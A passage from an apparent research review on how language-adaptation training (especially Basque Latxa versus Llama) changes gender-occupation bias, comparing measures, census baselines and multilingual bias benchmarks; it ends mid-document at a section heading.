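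The main system often chose the rarer form. In Spanish, 173 of the 197 feminine words it produced were more common in the masculine. The published counts also show how much a particular word's frequency mattered.

| Target language | Feminine chosen when the masculine was more common | Feminine chosen when the feminine was more common |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 173 of 394 (44%) | 24 of 46 (52%) |
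| French | 130 of 317 (41%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Italian | 140 of 332 (42%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

If the system had copied the more common form of each word, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The actual differences are between 6 and 17 percentage points. Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learned a broad pattern in which masculine forms prevail, rather than a separate gender preference for each word.

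This is compatible with the OLMo results because the systems had different information. A speech translation system can use the speaker's voice, so it has less need to rely on word frequencies. The main system produced the correct form for at least 77% of the feminine words. OLMo had only the occupation as a cue. When the researchers removed the audio, the translation system strongly favored masculine forms.

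These results make the content view more plausible for a model's overall readiness to write about women than for its ranking of occupations by how strongly it associates them with women. Further training seems able to change the overall readiness, as it did in BERTje and perhaps UlizaLlama3. There is less evidence that it changes the ranking. Latxa 3.1's closer match with Basque employment would require a change in the ranking, unless it came from understanding the Basque sentences better.

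### Gender in the Basque corpora

If the content of the adaptation data determines which gender patterns a model learns, the patterns Latxa learned should appear in its Basque training text. The first Latxa corpus was mostly news, encyclopedia articles and web pages, but Etxaniz and colleagues do not report how often women and men appear in it or in which occupations. Corral and colleagues do not report this for the corpus behind Llama-eus either. It is therefore unknown whether Basque text represents Basque working life more accurately than the text the Llama models were already trained on.

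News and encyclopedias may not give balanced information about work. Thaler and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographical entries are about women. Basque news may also quote politicians and company directors more often than housekeepers and cashiers. A model trained on such text could learn a lot about the Basque Country and still get a distorted picture of who works there.

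The Basque text alone is also unlikely to determine an adapted model's bias. Kimu was trained on the same corpus as Llama-eus but showed far less social bias than the Llama-based models in Zulaika and colleagues' writing tests.

Measuring gender in Basque text would take more work than it did in Dolma. Researchers could not count pronouns, so they would have to use first names and the few Basque words that specify gender. They would also have to work out which person in a sentence has the occupation. With those counts, they could check whether the occupations that appear most often with women in the Basque corpus are the ones that Latxa puts in the feminine more often than Llama does.

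## What counts as being sensitive to a gender pattern

Researchers disagree about adaptation partly because they have measured different things. Murillo and colleagues looked at the order of occupations, asking whether a model uses more feminine forms for jobs that employ more women. Kazemi and colleagues measured how far the overall balance of men and women shifts in scripts, and Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues measured the distance from an equal split. The same change in a model can improve its result on one of these measures and worsen it on another.

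### How the measures rank the same models

Take four invented occupations and three invented models, with these percentages of women:

| Occupation | Real share | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 15% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 0% | 50% |

Model A ranks the occupations correctly but has a strong masculine default. Model B amplifies the real differences, and Model C's output does not vary with the occupation. Each model scores best on at least one measure.

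| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real shares | 0.99 | 0.95 | undefined | A |
| Overall share of women (really 50%) | 12.5% | 50% | 50% | B and C |
| Average distance from the real shares, in points | 37.5 | 20 | 30 | B |
| Average distance from an equal split, in points | 37.5 | 50 | 0 | C |

Model A has a nearly perfect correlation because correlation does not depend on the overall level or the size of the differences. Model C's correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of the model's output, which is zero. A model that treats all occupations alike therefore gets no score on tracking.

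The slope of a straight line fitted to the model's shares contains some of the information that the correlation leaves out. With $f_i$ as the model's share of women in occupation $i$ and $w_i$ as the real share, the slope is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(w_i-\bar w)}{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2}.$$

The slope is 0.175 for Model A, 1.5 for Model B and 0 for Model C. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the real differences, and a slope between 0 and 1 means it understates them.

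Suppose adaptation turned Model C into Model B. A translation test like the Basque one would show that the model had learned to track employment, while a test against an equal split would show that its output had gone from perfectly even to as skewed as possible. Both results would be correct. If adaptation instead turned Model A into Model B, the correlation would fall slightly, even though the model's output had moved much closer to the real shares.

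However, differences in measurement cannot explain the whole disagreement about Latxa, because the results come from two models with different base models and training. Latxa 3.1 showed the better tracking, and Latxa 7B gave the skewed job recommendations.

### Norwegian and Japanese comparisons

Well before the Basque test, *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) compared the jobs that GPT-2 gave to men and women of different ethnicities with US labour statistics for 2019. The prompts mentioned every group equally often, so the paper first had to rescale the results to each group's real share of the workforce. Latxa 7B's job recommendations would need the same correction before being compared with employment figures, because each pronoun had the same number of prompts.

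In their 2022 study of Norwegian, Touileb and colleagues tested language models on 418 occupations. They hid the pronoun in sentences such as "she is a lawyer" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he". They checked whether the more likely pronoun matched the majority gender in that occupation, according to Norway's official figures. Their score, macro F1, averages how well a model identifies mostly female and mostly male occupations, and 1 is perfect. The four Norwegian models scored between 0.69 and 0.75, while the two multilingual models scored 0.52 and 0.65.

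This score depends only on which side of 50% an occupation falls. Model B would get a perfect 1 and Model A only 0.33, although the correlation puts Model A ahead. A Norwegian model could therefore have got a high score by exaggerating. The results suggest some exaggeration, because most of the models treated jobs that men and women share about equally, such as doctor and judge, as men's work.

The wording of the sentence also affected the scores. Changing "is a" to "works as a" lowered the score of one Norwegian model, NorBERT2, from 0.73 to 0.54, and raised another's from 0.75 to 0.82. When the sentence used a first name instead of the pronoun and the model had to supply the occupation, the smallest Norwegian model's score dropped to 0.35, below those of both multilingual models.

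A year later, the same researchers changed the measure and got very different results for NorBERT2. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) sorted occupations into mostly female, mostly male and balanced (45% to 55% of either gender). It averaged probabilities over 28 words and phrases, including "the aunt" and "the brothers", instead of using only "she" and "he". NorBERT2 put 34.7% of occupations in the correct group, and nearly all of those were mostly female. Correctly identified mostly male occupations made up less than 1% of the list. In 2022, the same model had identified mostly male occupations well, with an F1 of 0.83.

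*NorBench* (2023), a set of tests for Norwegian models, gives more scores of this type. Its figures for the three groups add up to 42.7% for the large version of NorBERT3 and 41.9% for the multilingual mBERT. The totals are almost equal, but NorBERT3's correct answers were mainly about women's jobs and mBERT's mainly about men's. The large version of XLM-RoBERTa, also multilingual, reached 46.6%, so the model built for Norwegian had no clear advantage on this measure.

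For Japanese, Ibaraki and colleagues (2024), whom Murillo and colleagues cite as a precedent, also compared language models with real employment. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words around them, to measure how strongly Japanese texts from 1900 to 1998 associated each occupation with women. These associations had a correlation of 0.364 with women's actual share of each occupation, so they explained about 13% of the variation in that share. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the associations in such text would therefore track employment only moderately.

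### Whether the pattern is local

Murillo and colleagues suggest that adaptation makes a model more sensitive to gender patterns "present in specific linguistic contexts". Their correlations with Basque employment figures cannot show that the model learned patterns specific to the Basque context, because it could match those figures by learning occupational patterns common to many countries.

Suppose that women's shares of occupations in the Basque Country and the United States correlate at 0.9. A model that followed only the American pattern, with a correlation of 0.45, could be expected to correlate with the Basque figures at about

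$$0.9\times 0.45\approx 0.41.$$

This is the correlation Latxa 70B actually had in Spanish. The 0.9 is an assumption, but the example shows that a result of this size does not require knowledge specific to Basque.

The same translations have not been correlated with Spanish, French and US statistics. The effect of adaptation would be measured by how much each correlation rises from Llama to Latxa. If the rise is the same for every country's figures, say 0.2, Latxa has become better at recognizing occupations or at applying a widespread pattern. A larger rise for the Basque figures would be evidence that Latxa had learned a local pattern.

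Occupations in which countries differ provide a sharper test. For each one, researchers could take the change in the model's feminine share and the difference between the two countries:

$$\Delta f_i=f_i^{\text{Latxa}}-f_i^{\text{Llama}},\qquad d_i=w_i^{\text{Basque}}-w_i^{\text{US}}.$$

If Latxa learned local patterns, $\Delta f_i$ should tend to be higher where $d_i$ is higher, meaning that adaptation should increase feminine forms most in occupations where Basque women are better represented than American women. A closer match with the Basque figures than with the US ones might still reflect a pattern common to Spain or much of Europe, so the test would have to be repeated with Spanish statistics. That test would be harder because the Basque and Spanish figures probably differ in few of the 78 occupations.

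*Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (González, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) made an early version of this check. It used languages such as Swedish, in which "the engineer takes his glasses" has two translations. The reflexive *sina* means the glasses are the engineer's own and does not show gender. *Hans* ("his") and *hennes* ("her") mean they belong to someone else. Google Translate used the reflexive form for 90.0% of English sentences with "his" but 73.1% of those with "her".

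For each occupation, the researchers calculated how many more errors the system made with "her" than with "his". A negative correlation with women's share of the occupation means that "her" caused fewer extra errors in jobs where women are more common. This correlation was stronger with national statistics than with American ones for translation into Swedish (−0.31 versus −0.14) and Russian (−0.31 versus −0.20). They report no such difference for translation into Danish, and for language modelling the difference was not significant.

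These differences are suggestive at most. The Swedish comparison covers 50 occupations. If Swedish and American employment shares correlate at 0.8, Dunn and Clark's test gives a z of about 1.9, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. This calculation is not in the paper, and a higher correlation between the two countries would make the difference significant. The systems were also not matched pairs, so the result is about the choice of reference, not the effect of adaptation.

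González and colleagues also found occupations that would suit the sharper test. Labour statistics correlated strongly across the countries they studied, but women made up 57% of painters in Russia, compared with 5.7% in the United States and 8% in Sweden. If a model adapted to Russian presented painters as women more often than its base model did, the change would be hard to explain by a pattern common to all three countries.

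The country comparison also needs a baseline. In the 2023 study by Touileb and colleagues, the English model BERT put 35.3% of occupations in the correct group using British figures and 43.3% using American ones. The increase probably reflects a larger proportion of mostly female occupations in the American list, not a better representation of American working life. RoBERTa improved slightly more, from 34.6% to 42.8%, although its correct answers were all mostly female occupations. A model that treats every job as female would be expected to get the same scores as RoBERTa.

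### One language, several societies

Even a successful local test would not show which population the model had learned about. Basque speakers live in Spain and France, which have separate labour markets. Lanbide, whose employment figures Murillo and colleagues used, serves only the Basque Autonomous Community in Spain. Its figures leave out Basque speakers in France and Navarre but include workers who speak only Spanish. Latxa could learn Basque employment patterns from Spanish text, or the Basque text it learns from could describe places that Lanbide does not cover.

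The mismatch is larger for Spanish. It is an official language in about 20 countries, so a developer adapting a model to Spanish has no single labour market to match. If most of the added text came from Spain, the model could track employment in Spain better but employment in Mexico worse. Touileb and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their tests of French models, which used only figures from France.

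Researchers can separate the effects of language and country by varying each independently. They could ask an adapted model, in Spanish, about workers in Mexico, Spain and Argentina, then ask about workers in Bilbao in both Basque and Spanish. Answers that change with the country would point to knowledge of societies. If the answers about Bilbao change with the language, the model is responding to the language itself or to the kinds of text it was trained on in that language. Repeating the questions with the base model would show which response came from adaptation.

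### Comparing models with human personality data

Gender patterns can involve personality as well as employment. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared six models with personality surveys from 48 countries. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager who had already decided to hire a candidate, then to rate that candidate on 100 statements such as "He/she worries about little things". The only detail the prompt gave about the candidate was their sex. Each model completed the questionnaire 400 times for a woman and 400 times for a man, in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese.

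The main results concern emotionality, which combines fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The researchers measured the gap between women and men as

$$d=\frac{M_{\text{women}}-M_{\text{men}}}{(SD_{\text{women}}+SD_{\text{men}})/2},$$

where $M$ is the average rating and $SD$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. They describe four patterns, illustrated by these cases:

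| Pattern | Model and language | Trait | Model's gap | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance: close to the human gap | Syn-Pro in Japanese | Emotionality | 0.54 | 0.47 (Japan) |
| Reorganization: the parts differ from the human pattern | Syn-Pro in Japanese | Anxiety | −0.04 | 0.14 (Japan) |
| Suppression: much smaller than the human gap | DeepSeek in Chinese | Emotionality | 0.11 | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
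| Amplification: much larger than the human gap | Claude in Korean | Emotionality | 2.04 | 0.41 (South Korea) |

Syn-Pro, a model made for the Japanese market, had an overall gender gap close to the Japanese one only because it exaggerated the gap in sentimentality and understated the gaps in fearfulness and anxiety, even reversing the direction for anxiety. An average can therefore match a society's even when its components do not. Similarly, Models B and C had the right overall share of women but the wrong shares for individual occupations.

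Syn-Pro's match with the human figures is not clearly specific to Japan either. The 95% confidence interval for its gap runs from 0.40 to 0.69, which includes the human figures for South Korea (0.41) and Hong Kong (0.65) as well as Japan. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also matched the Japanese figure when prompted in Japanese. Hong Kong stands in for mainland China, which the surveys did not cover.

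The fivefold amplification in Korean depends on how much the answers vary. Repeated answers from one model may vary less than answers from different people, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes $d$ larger. Claude's ratings of women and men differed by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of only about 0.20. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference would give a $d$ of 0.82, which is twice the Korean figure, so Claude would still exaggerate the gap, but by much less. The tasks also differed, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, because people described themselves while the models judged a stranger.

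The gaps averaged 1.27 in the three American models and 0.24 in the three East Asian ones. This difference is weak evidence about language adaptation, because a model built for a language and a model from another company may differ in other ways too.

### Whether matching society is accuracy or harm

Choosing a reference distribution also means deciding what a model ought to do. Touileb and colleagues defend comparing models with present society because occupations do differ by gender. They argue that it is not necessarily a problem if a model reflects the fact that most Norwegian nurses are women. Comparison with real employment figures also reveals errors that comparison with an equal split would miss, such as a translation system translating half of all Basque housekeepers as men.

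The case for accuracy seems strongest when a system must guess. If a source sentence gives no gender and the translation requires one, the chance of guessing a real worker's gender correctly is

$$w_if_i+(1-w_i)(1-f_i).$$

Averaged over the four invented occupations, the chance of guessing a worker's gender correctly is 53.5% for Model A, 80% for Model B and 50% for Model C. A model whose output matched the real shares exactly would be right only 70% of the time. Model B guesses best even though it amplifies stereotypes, describing every man in the first two occupations as a woman and every woman in the other two as a man. Because the model that is most accurate about individual workers can misrepresent the workforce, the goal of accuracy is not enough by itself to decide which reference to use.

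Public beliefs and official statistics can also give different pictures of society. In India, the survey by Kazemi and colleagues agreed closely with labour statistics for formal jobs, but for informal jobs the correlation was −0.01. A model could therefore reproduce Indians' beliefs about informal work and still be almost uncorrelated with the official figures.

The best argument for an equal split between men and women is that an accurate statistic about a group can be a harmful basis for treating a person. Touileb and colleagues give the example of a system that uses the shortage of male nurses to reject men who apply for nursing jobs. The system would be right that few nurses in Norway are men, but its rejections would help keep the number low. Current employment patterns also partly result from past exclusion, so a model that repeats them in job advice or children's stories treats the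 effects of that exclusion as a standard. An equal split avoids this, although it may require the model to depart from the facts.

Touileb and colleagues recommend reporting both comparisons, which is sensible for research but does not settle how a product should behave. That depends more on the product's use than on the model. A summary of the Basque workforce should follow employment figures, while career advice should not change when only the pronoun does. In translation, giving both the masculine and feminine forms is often better than guessing. Fiction has no factual answer, because a writer may want a story to resemble society or to depart from it. If Latxa 3.1 did learn which jobs men and women hold in the Basque Country, that knowledge would be useful in the workforce summary but a risk in a recruitment tool.

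## Whether a changed score shows changed bias or better command of the language

Latxa 3.1 matches Basque employment figures more closely than its base model, Llama 3.1, but this may be because it understands Basque better, not because it learned anything new about which jobs women hold. Llama 3.1 could already have had the same associations but lacked the Basque to apply them. The same doubt applies whenever an adapted model understands a test much better than its base model does.

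### How better reading can change a score

This explanation assumes that a model cannot express an association with an occupation if it misreads that occupation's name, that adaptation improves reading, and that associations learned in one language carry over to others. If the last assumption holds, a model that links nurses with women in English will do the same with the Basque *erizaina* once it recognizes the word.

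Misreadings distort gender scores. Murillo and colleagues found that MADLAD-400, a translation model for 400 languages, often turned *ertzain* ("Basque police officer") into *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force. That name is feminine in Spanish, so MADLAD appeared to translate far too many police officers as women. Its GRAPE-F score for the occupation was 3.09, the highest of any system in Spanish.

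There is also little doubt that adaptation improves reading, because Latxa and Llama-eus both did much better than their base models on Basque tests. The premise that associations carry over between languages is the least certain.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much misreading would explain Latxa 3.1's gain. Suppose that Llama and Latxa have identical associations and that Latxa reads every occupation correctly. Llama reads only a share $k$ of the occupations correctly and mistakes each of the others for some random job. The misread occupations add variation to Llama's feminine shares but nothing to their relationship with employment, so

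$$r_{\text{Llama}}\approx k\,r_{\text{Latxa}}.$$

This gives 53% for Llama 70B and 24% for Llama 8B when translating into Spanish, and 72% and 51% when translating into French. The Basque sentences are the same for both target languages, so the shares should be the same. The mismatch is only weak evidence against the explanation, because each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2.

Llama would also have to fail on particular words. If it misread each occupation in a random half of the sentences, all the feminine shares would move towards the average in the same proportion, and the correlation would hardly change.

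### Signs of weak Basque in the existing results

In the multiple-choice test by Zulaika and Saralegi, Latxa 7B had almost no measurable bias, but it also answered few questions correctly. The table compares it with the two larger Latxa models based on Llama 2. Accuracy refers to the clarified questions, where the text contains the answer.

| Result in Basque | Latxa 7B | Latxa 13B | Latxa 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
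| All categories, accuracy | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| All categories, ambiguous bias | −1.96 | −6.27 | −17.68 |
| All categories, clarified bias | −1.36 | −7.11 | −3.58 |
| Gender, accuracy | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gender, ambiguous bias | −1.95 | −1.03 | −5.43 |
| Gender, clarified bias | −1.78 | −6.32 | −2.41 |

Guessing among three answers gives an accuracy of 0.33. Latxa 7B's accuracy of 0.42 is what a model would score if it could answer only about 13% of the questions and guessed on the rest. Its low bias scores are therefore not evidence that it lacks stereotypes. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found that it gave strongly gendered job suggestions when prompted in English. Weak Basque may not be the only reason for the low accuracy, since a small model can also do badly on the multiple-choice format.

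Better comprehension of the language can raise or lower the clarified score. The score is near 0 both for a model that guesses at random and for one that answers everything correctly. Above 50% accuracy, the largest possible accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped questions is twice the error rate, or 44 points for Latxa 70B and 10 points for a model with 95% accuracy. The score can therefore grow as accuracy first rises above chance and shrink again as accuracy rises further, which is the pattern in the table.

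Murillo and colleagues found signs of unstable Basque in Llama 3.1 8B. They had each system translate masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences into Basque, then compared the error rates, measured as the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a reference translation, as a percentage of the reference's length. When translating from Spanish, the error rates for the two versions differed by 0.5 points for Latxa 3.1 8B and 21 points for Llama. When translating from English, they differed by 0.6 and 61 points. Llama's error rates were lower for the feminine versions.

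These gaps probably do not reflect a preference for women. Neither was statistically significant, and a score based on matching characters showed almost no difference. A few translations that repeat themselves hundreds of times could explain the gaps, because each adds a huge number of edits. But the sentences test how well Llama writes Basque. It may read Basque better, and the occupation test requires it to read Basque and write Spanish or French.

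The high correlations of some translation systems also suggest that skill matters. NLLB-200 tracked Basque employment more closely than either Latxa model did, without any special training on Basque society. But other capable systems had low correlations. Elia's correlation in Spanish was only 0.246, although its Basque was good enough for Zulaika and Saralegi to use it for the first draft of their test. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 0.191, slightly below Llama 70B. MADLAD's correlation was 0.385 in Spanish but 0.195 in French. It translated the same Basque sentences both times, so something other than its comprehension of Basque must account for much of that gap, unless the gap is due to chance.

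### Stronger models often stereotype more

Research on other languages supports a link between skill and stereotyping. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 models in 30 European languages with sentences about 16 gender stereotypes. "I am emotional", for instance, is *Som emotívny* in Slovak for a man and *Som emotívna* for a woman. Where a sentence does not show gender, the researchers added a phrase such as "he said" or "she said". They then measured how strongly each model preferred the masculine version, averaged this over the masculine stereotypes ($q_m$) and the feminine ones ($q_f$), and took the ratio

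$$g_s=\frac{q_m}{q_f}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no stereotyping, even if the model generally prefers masculine forms. The ratio rose with model size in every model family. It was also generally higher in languages that a model officially supports, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to better overall performance in those languages.

Their results fit the skill explanation, but they do not rule out that the models learned new stereotypes. Developers usually train a model on more text in the languages it supports. The model can improve its grammar and vocabulary and also learn new stereotypes from this extra text, so both explanations predict a higher ratio.

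Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025), in *ESBBQ and CABBQ*, found a similar link in Spanish and Catalan. They adapted BBQ to Spain using a public survey on stereotypes, producing 27,320 questions in each language. The instruction-tuned models that were most accurate on clarified questions also tended to be the most biased on them. Salamandra 7B, trained with an emphasis on Spanish and Catalan, was the most accurate on clarified questions and the most biased on ambiguous ones. They warn that small models with low bias scores may have learned stereotypes that they are too weak to express in this test.

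The link with model size also exists in English. In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) gave models sentences that mention one person by occupation and one other person, and asked which of them a pronoun refers to. Larger models made fewer mistakes, including fewer that depended on the pronoun's gender. But a larger share of their mistakes followed a stereotype, rising from 17% in the smallest DeBERTa model to 41% in the largest. The number of biased errors can therefore fall as a model improves while their share of all errors rises.

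Tests in Konkani, an Indian language, show that a model can have some command of a language without showing associations in it. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested five encoders in English and Konkani on 313 newly written pairs of sentences about groups in the state of Goa. It also measured how often each model gave a sensible sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one. Guessing would give 50% on both measures.

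| Model | Sensible sentence preferred, Konkani | Stereotype preferred, Konkani | Stereotype preferred, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 43.5% | 50.5% | 53.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 52.7% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 91.4% | 49.2% | 62.3% |

The lack of bias in mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa is uninformative because they could not distinguish sensible Konkani from nonsense. IndicBERT-v2 could, but it did not show the stereotypes in Konkani that it favoured in English. Command of the language was evidently not enough to make them appear. The result is weak evidence about gender, which only 12 of the pairs cover. Rejecting nonsense is also easier than understanding the name of a Goan community.

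### Why a lower average may not mean less bias

If poor comprehension hides a model's bias, its bias scores should be lower in languages it knows less well. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) found lower scores outside English but showed that they have several possible explanations. The study tested ten open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, in English and seven other languages. Each of its 362 English items has a short context, a stereotyped continuation $s^+$ and a counter-stereotyped one $s^-$. For example, a context about a nurse's night shift continues with either "she" or "he" being exhausted. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages.

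The stereotype score compares the probabilities of the two continuations:

$$\text{SS}=\frac{e^{\ell(s^+)}}{e^{\ell(s^+)}+e^{\ell(s^-)}},$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A score of 0.5 means that the model has no preference.

Even rewording the items in the same language can change this score. Kumar therefore translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, then measured how far each model's average moved. This noise floor was typically 0.008, so a difference of that size between two languages could be due to wording and the choice of items.

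| Language | Average score | Drop from English | Correlation with the English scores, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 0.007 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.519 | 0.017 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 0.019 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 0.026 | 0.13 |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| Reworded English | – | 0.008 | 0.48 |

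All ten models had lower averages in all seven other languages. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili clearly exceeded the effect of rewording, while the drop in Spanish did not. Gender items had the clearest drop of any category, at 0.039.

Kumar found that individual scores in the other languages were about as far from 0.5 as in English, whereas poor comprehension alone would have moved them closer to 0.5. The models also agreed with one another about as much as in English. When another model reworded Hindi and Spanish items within the same language, the old and new scores correlated at 0.84 and 0.82. The models therefore had consistent preferences in these languages, but these often differed from their English ones and partly cancelled out in the average. For one item about an elderly woman and a new smartphone, Aya-23 favoured the stereotype in English (0.83) and Chinese (0.88) but not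 in Spanish (0.32).

Consistent preferences do not prove that the models understood the text well, because they were all given the same translations and could have reacted to the same surface features. They were also worse than in English at distinguishing the two continuations from an unrelated sentence. Kumar concludes that the average cannot show whether bias is lower or the pattern of preferences is different.

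The models' averages ranged from 0.521 to 0.552 in English, but their averages across seven other languages ranged only from 0.510 to 0.521. If scores are compressed outside English, an adapted model and its base model could look alike in Basque despite having different associations. However, averaging across languages evens out differences between models. In Swahili alone, the models ranged from 0.491 to 0.528, a wider spread than in English.

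Kumar also tested whether models with a regional focus score differently from English-focused ones. The estimated difference was −0.000, with a p-value of 0.86. This is only weak evidence that adaptation has no effect. The study doesn't compare any of the three regional models (Qwen, Yi and SOLAR) with a base model, and SOLAR's training data was mostly English, although its developer is Korean. The estimate also pools all the languages. In Chinese, the two Chinese-built models, Qwen (0.533) and Yi (0.529), had the highest scores of the ten. This is consistent with better command of a language bringing out stereotypes, or with Chinese text teaching them, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

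### Whether the distinction matters to users

Even if Latxa's bias score rose only because the model understands Basque better, people who switch to it from Llama will be using a model whose gender choices depend more on the occupation. This affects them whether the associations came from Basque newspapers or English web pages. A school that wants to use an adapted model for career advice should therefore test that model's output rather than rely on a low bias score from a base model that barely understood the questions.

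This is a good reason to take the change in output seriously, but it does not show that the model learned anything about Basque society. The source of the change also affects how developers can correct it. If the Basque text taught the model a stereotype, they could add more balanced text. If the base model already had the stereotype, even balanced Basque text could bring it out by improving the model's understanding of Basque. Developers would then have to change the model's existing associations or start from a different model.

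### Checks that separate the two explanations

The most direct check is to score only the items that both models understand. Before comparing bias across languages, Levy and colleagues compared accuracy on a sentiment test without bias content and grouped the languages with similar results. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) went further in *MBBQ*, a version of BBQ in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. They made a control set by replacing the people in each question with two first names of the same gender, so a model could not use a gender stereotype to choose between them. They excluded two of the seven models for poor accuracy, then scored each of the others only on the question templates it answered better than chance in all four languages.

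Significant differences between languages remained for some models, so language skill did not fully explain them. But templates only had to be answered with better-than-chance accuracy to pass, which is a low bar. On those that passed, Llama 2-Chat answered only 37% to 43% of the clarified questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

Murillo and colleagues could easily filter the Basque translation test more strictly, because they already extracted the occupation from each translation. They could recalculate the correlations using only items whose occupation both Llama and Latxa translated correctly. If the gain disappeared, better reading would be the likely explanation. However, the filter would remove some rare occupations and leave less data for detecting a difference.

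A second safeguard is to check the quality of the test items. Kumar had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each translation kept the contrast between the two continuations, and 69% fully did. On those translations alone, the score still dropped by 0.018 more than on reworded English, compared with 0.020 for all translations. Gender items need extra care because sentences that differ only in a pronoun can become identical in translation, as many did in the Basque occupation test. Kumar removed 37 translations in which the two continuations had become the same. Both models in a matched pair are tested on the same items, but a poor translation may still have more effect on the model with the weaker command of the language.

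Testing the base model in its strongest language can reveal whether it had the associations before adaptation. According to *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), 8B Llama models seem to have less gender bias in Russian and Chinese than in English, as they would if weaker reading hid some of it. On the questions that Zulaika and Saralegi adapted to Basque society, Llama 3.1 8B's average bias was also larger in English, at more than twice the Basque figure, but its gender score was slightly smaller in English than in Basque.

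Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the clarified gender questions was also almost the same in English (0.82) as in Basque (0.80), and adaptation hardly changed it. Better command of Basque is therefore unlikely to have masked a change in the tilt towards the stereotype, which stayed at about 10%. Across all eight categories, changes in accuracy barely correlated with changes in the tilt.

Researchers could test Latxa 3.1's gain in translation the same way. They would write the occupation sentences in English without revealing gender, have both models translate them into Spanish, and compare the correlations with Basque employment.

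| Test | If adaptation only improved reading | If adaptation changed the associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with English sentences | About as high as Latxa with Basque sentences | Lower than Latxa with Basque sentences |
| Latxa with English sentences | Same as Llama with English sentences | Higher than Llama with English sentences |
| Both with Basque sentences they read correctly | No difference | Latxa higher |

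The prediction that Latxa would score higher with English sentences assumes that associations learned from Basque carry over to English, which the Konkani results make doubtful. A higher score would still be strong evidence that Latxa had learned such associations, because Basque training is unlikely to improve a model's English. For the same reason, better English probably does not explain the skewed job suggestions that Latxa 7B gave in English, although weaker English might.

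## Which training stage and which test conditions produce the difference

Even a matched pair of base and adapted models shows only the combined effect of everything the developers changed. Besides training on new text, developers often add new instructions with answers and sometimes a new vocabulary. The extra training can also weaken the effects of the base model's earlier safety training, and this weakening may itself change a gender score.

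### The recipe for Latxa 3.1

Sainz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests. They trained it on a mixture of the Basque corpus from the earlier Latxa models (about 3.5 billion tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary) and a million English instructions with answers (about 350 million tokens). They made four passes over the mixture, or about 15 billion tokens, of which roughly 9% were instructions.

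Llama generated the instructions itself. The researchers gave it only the opening of a conversation, up to the point where a user would type, and it generated both the request and the answer. Different openings steered it towards general questions, maths, arithmetic, programming or translation. The researchers trained each size of Latxa on instructions from the Llama model of the same size, to keep knowledge from stronger models out of the experiment.

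The 70B model received no Basque instructions. Three 8B versions used English instructions, Basque translations of them, or both, and each averaged about 64% on Basque tests. The paper does not identify which version was released as Latxa 3.1 8B, but its bias tests use the one with English instructions.

The order of the training stages made little difference. When the researchers started from plain Llama 3.1, teaching it Basque first and instructions afterwards gave an average of 60.9%, the same as teaching both at once. The choice of starting model mattered more, especially for bias and safety. The bias column below gives accuracy on BBQ across all categories.

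| 8B model | BBQ, Basque | BBQ, English | Unsafe answers, Basque | Unsafe answers, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 71.0% | 87.7% | 8% | 4% |
| Basque version of Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70.8% | 87.1% | 24% | 16% |
| Basque version of plain Llama 3.1 | 51.7% | 72.4% | 44% | 20% |

The two Basque versions had the same additional training, but their BBQ accuracy in Basque differed by 19 points. They differed by only 7 points on Belebele, the general reading test. Much of the BBQ gap therefore probably comes from Meta's instruction tuning and alignment, whose effects persisted after the Basque training. However, BBQ accuracy does not show whether the wrong answers followed a stereotype, and these figures combine gender with the other categories.

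Safety training may have survived less well. Sainz and colleagues attribute Llama's low rate of unsafe answers in Basque to poor comprehension, which made its answers incoherent but harmless. Poor comprehension cannot explain why the rate rose in English. However, the percentages imply that there were only 25 unsafe prompts, so the number of unsafe answers in English rose from one to four. In the 70B model, the rate fell in both languages.

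### Which ingredient could have changed the translations

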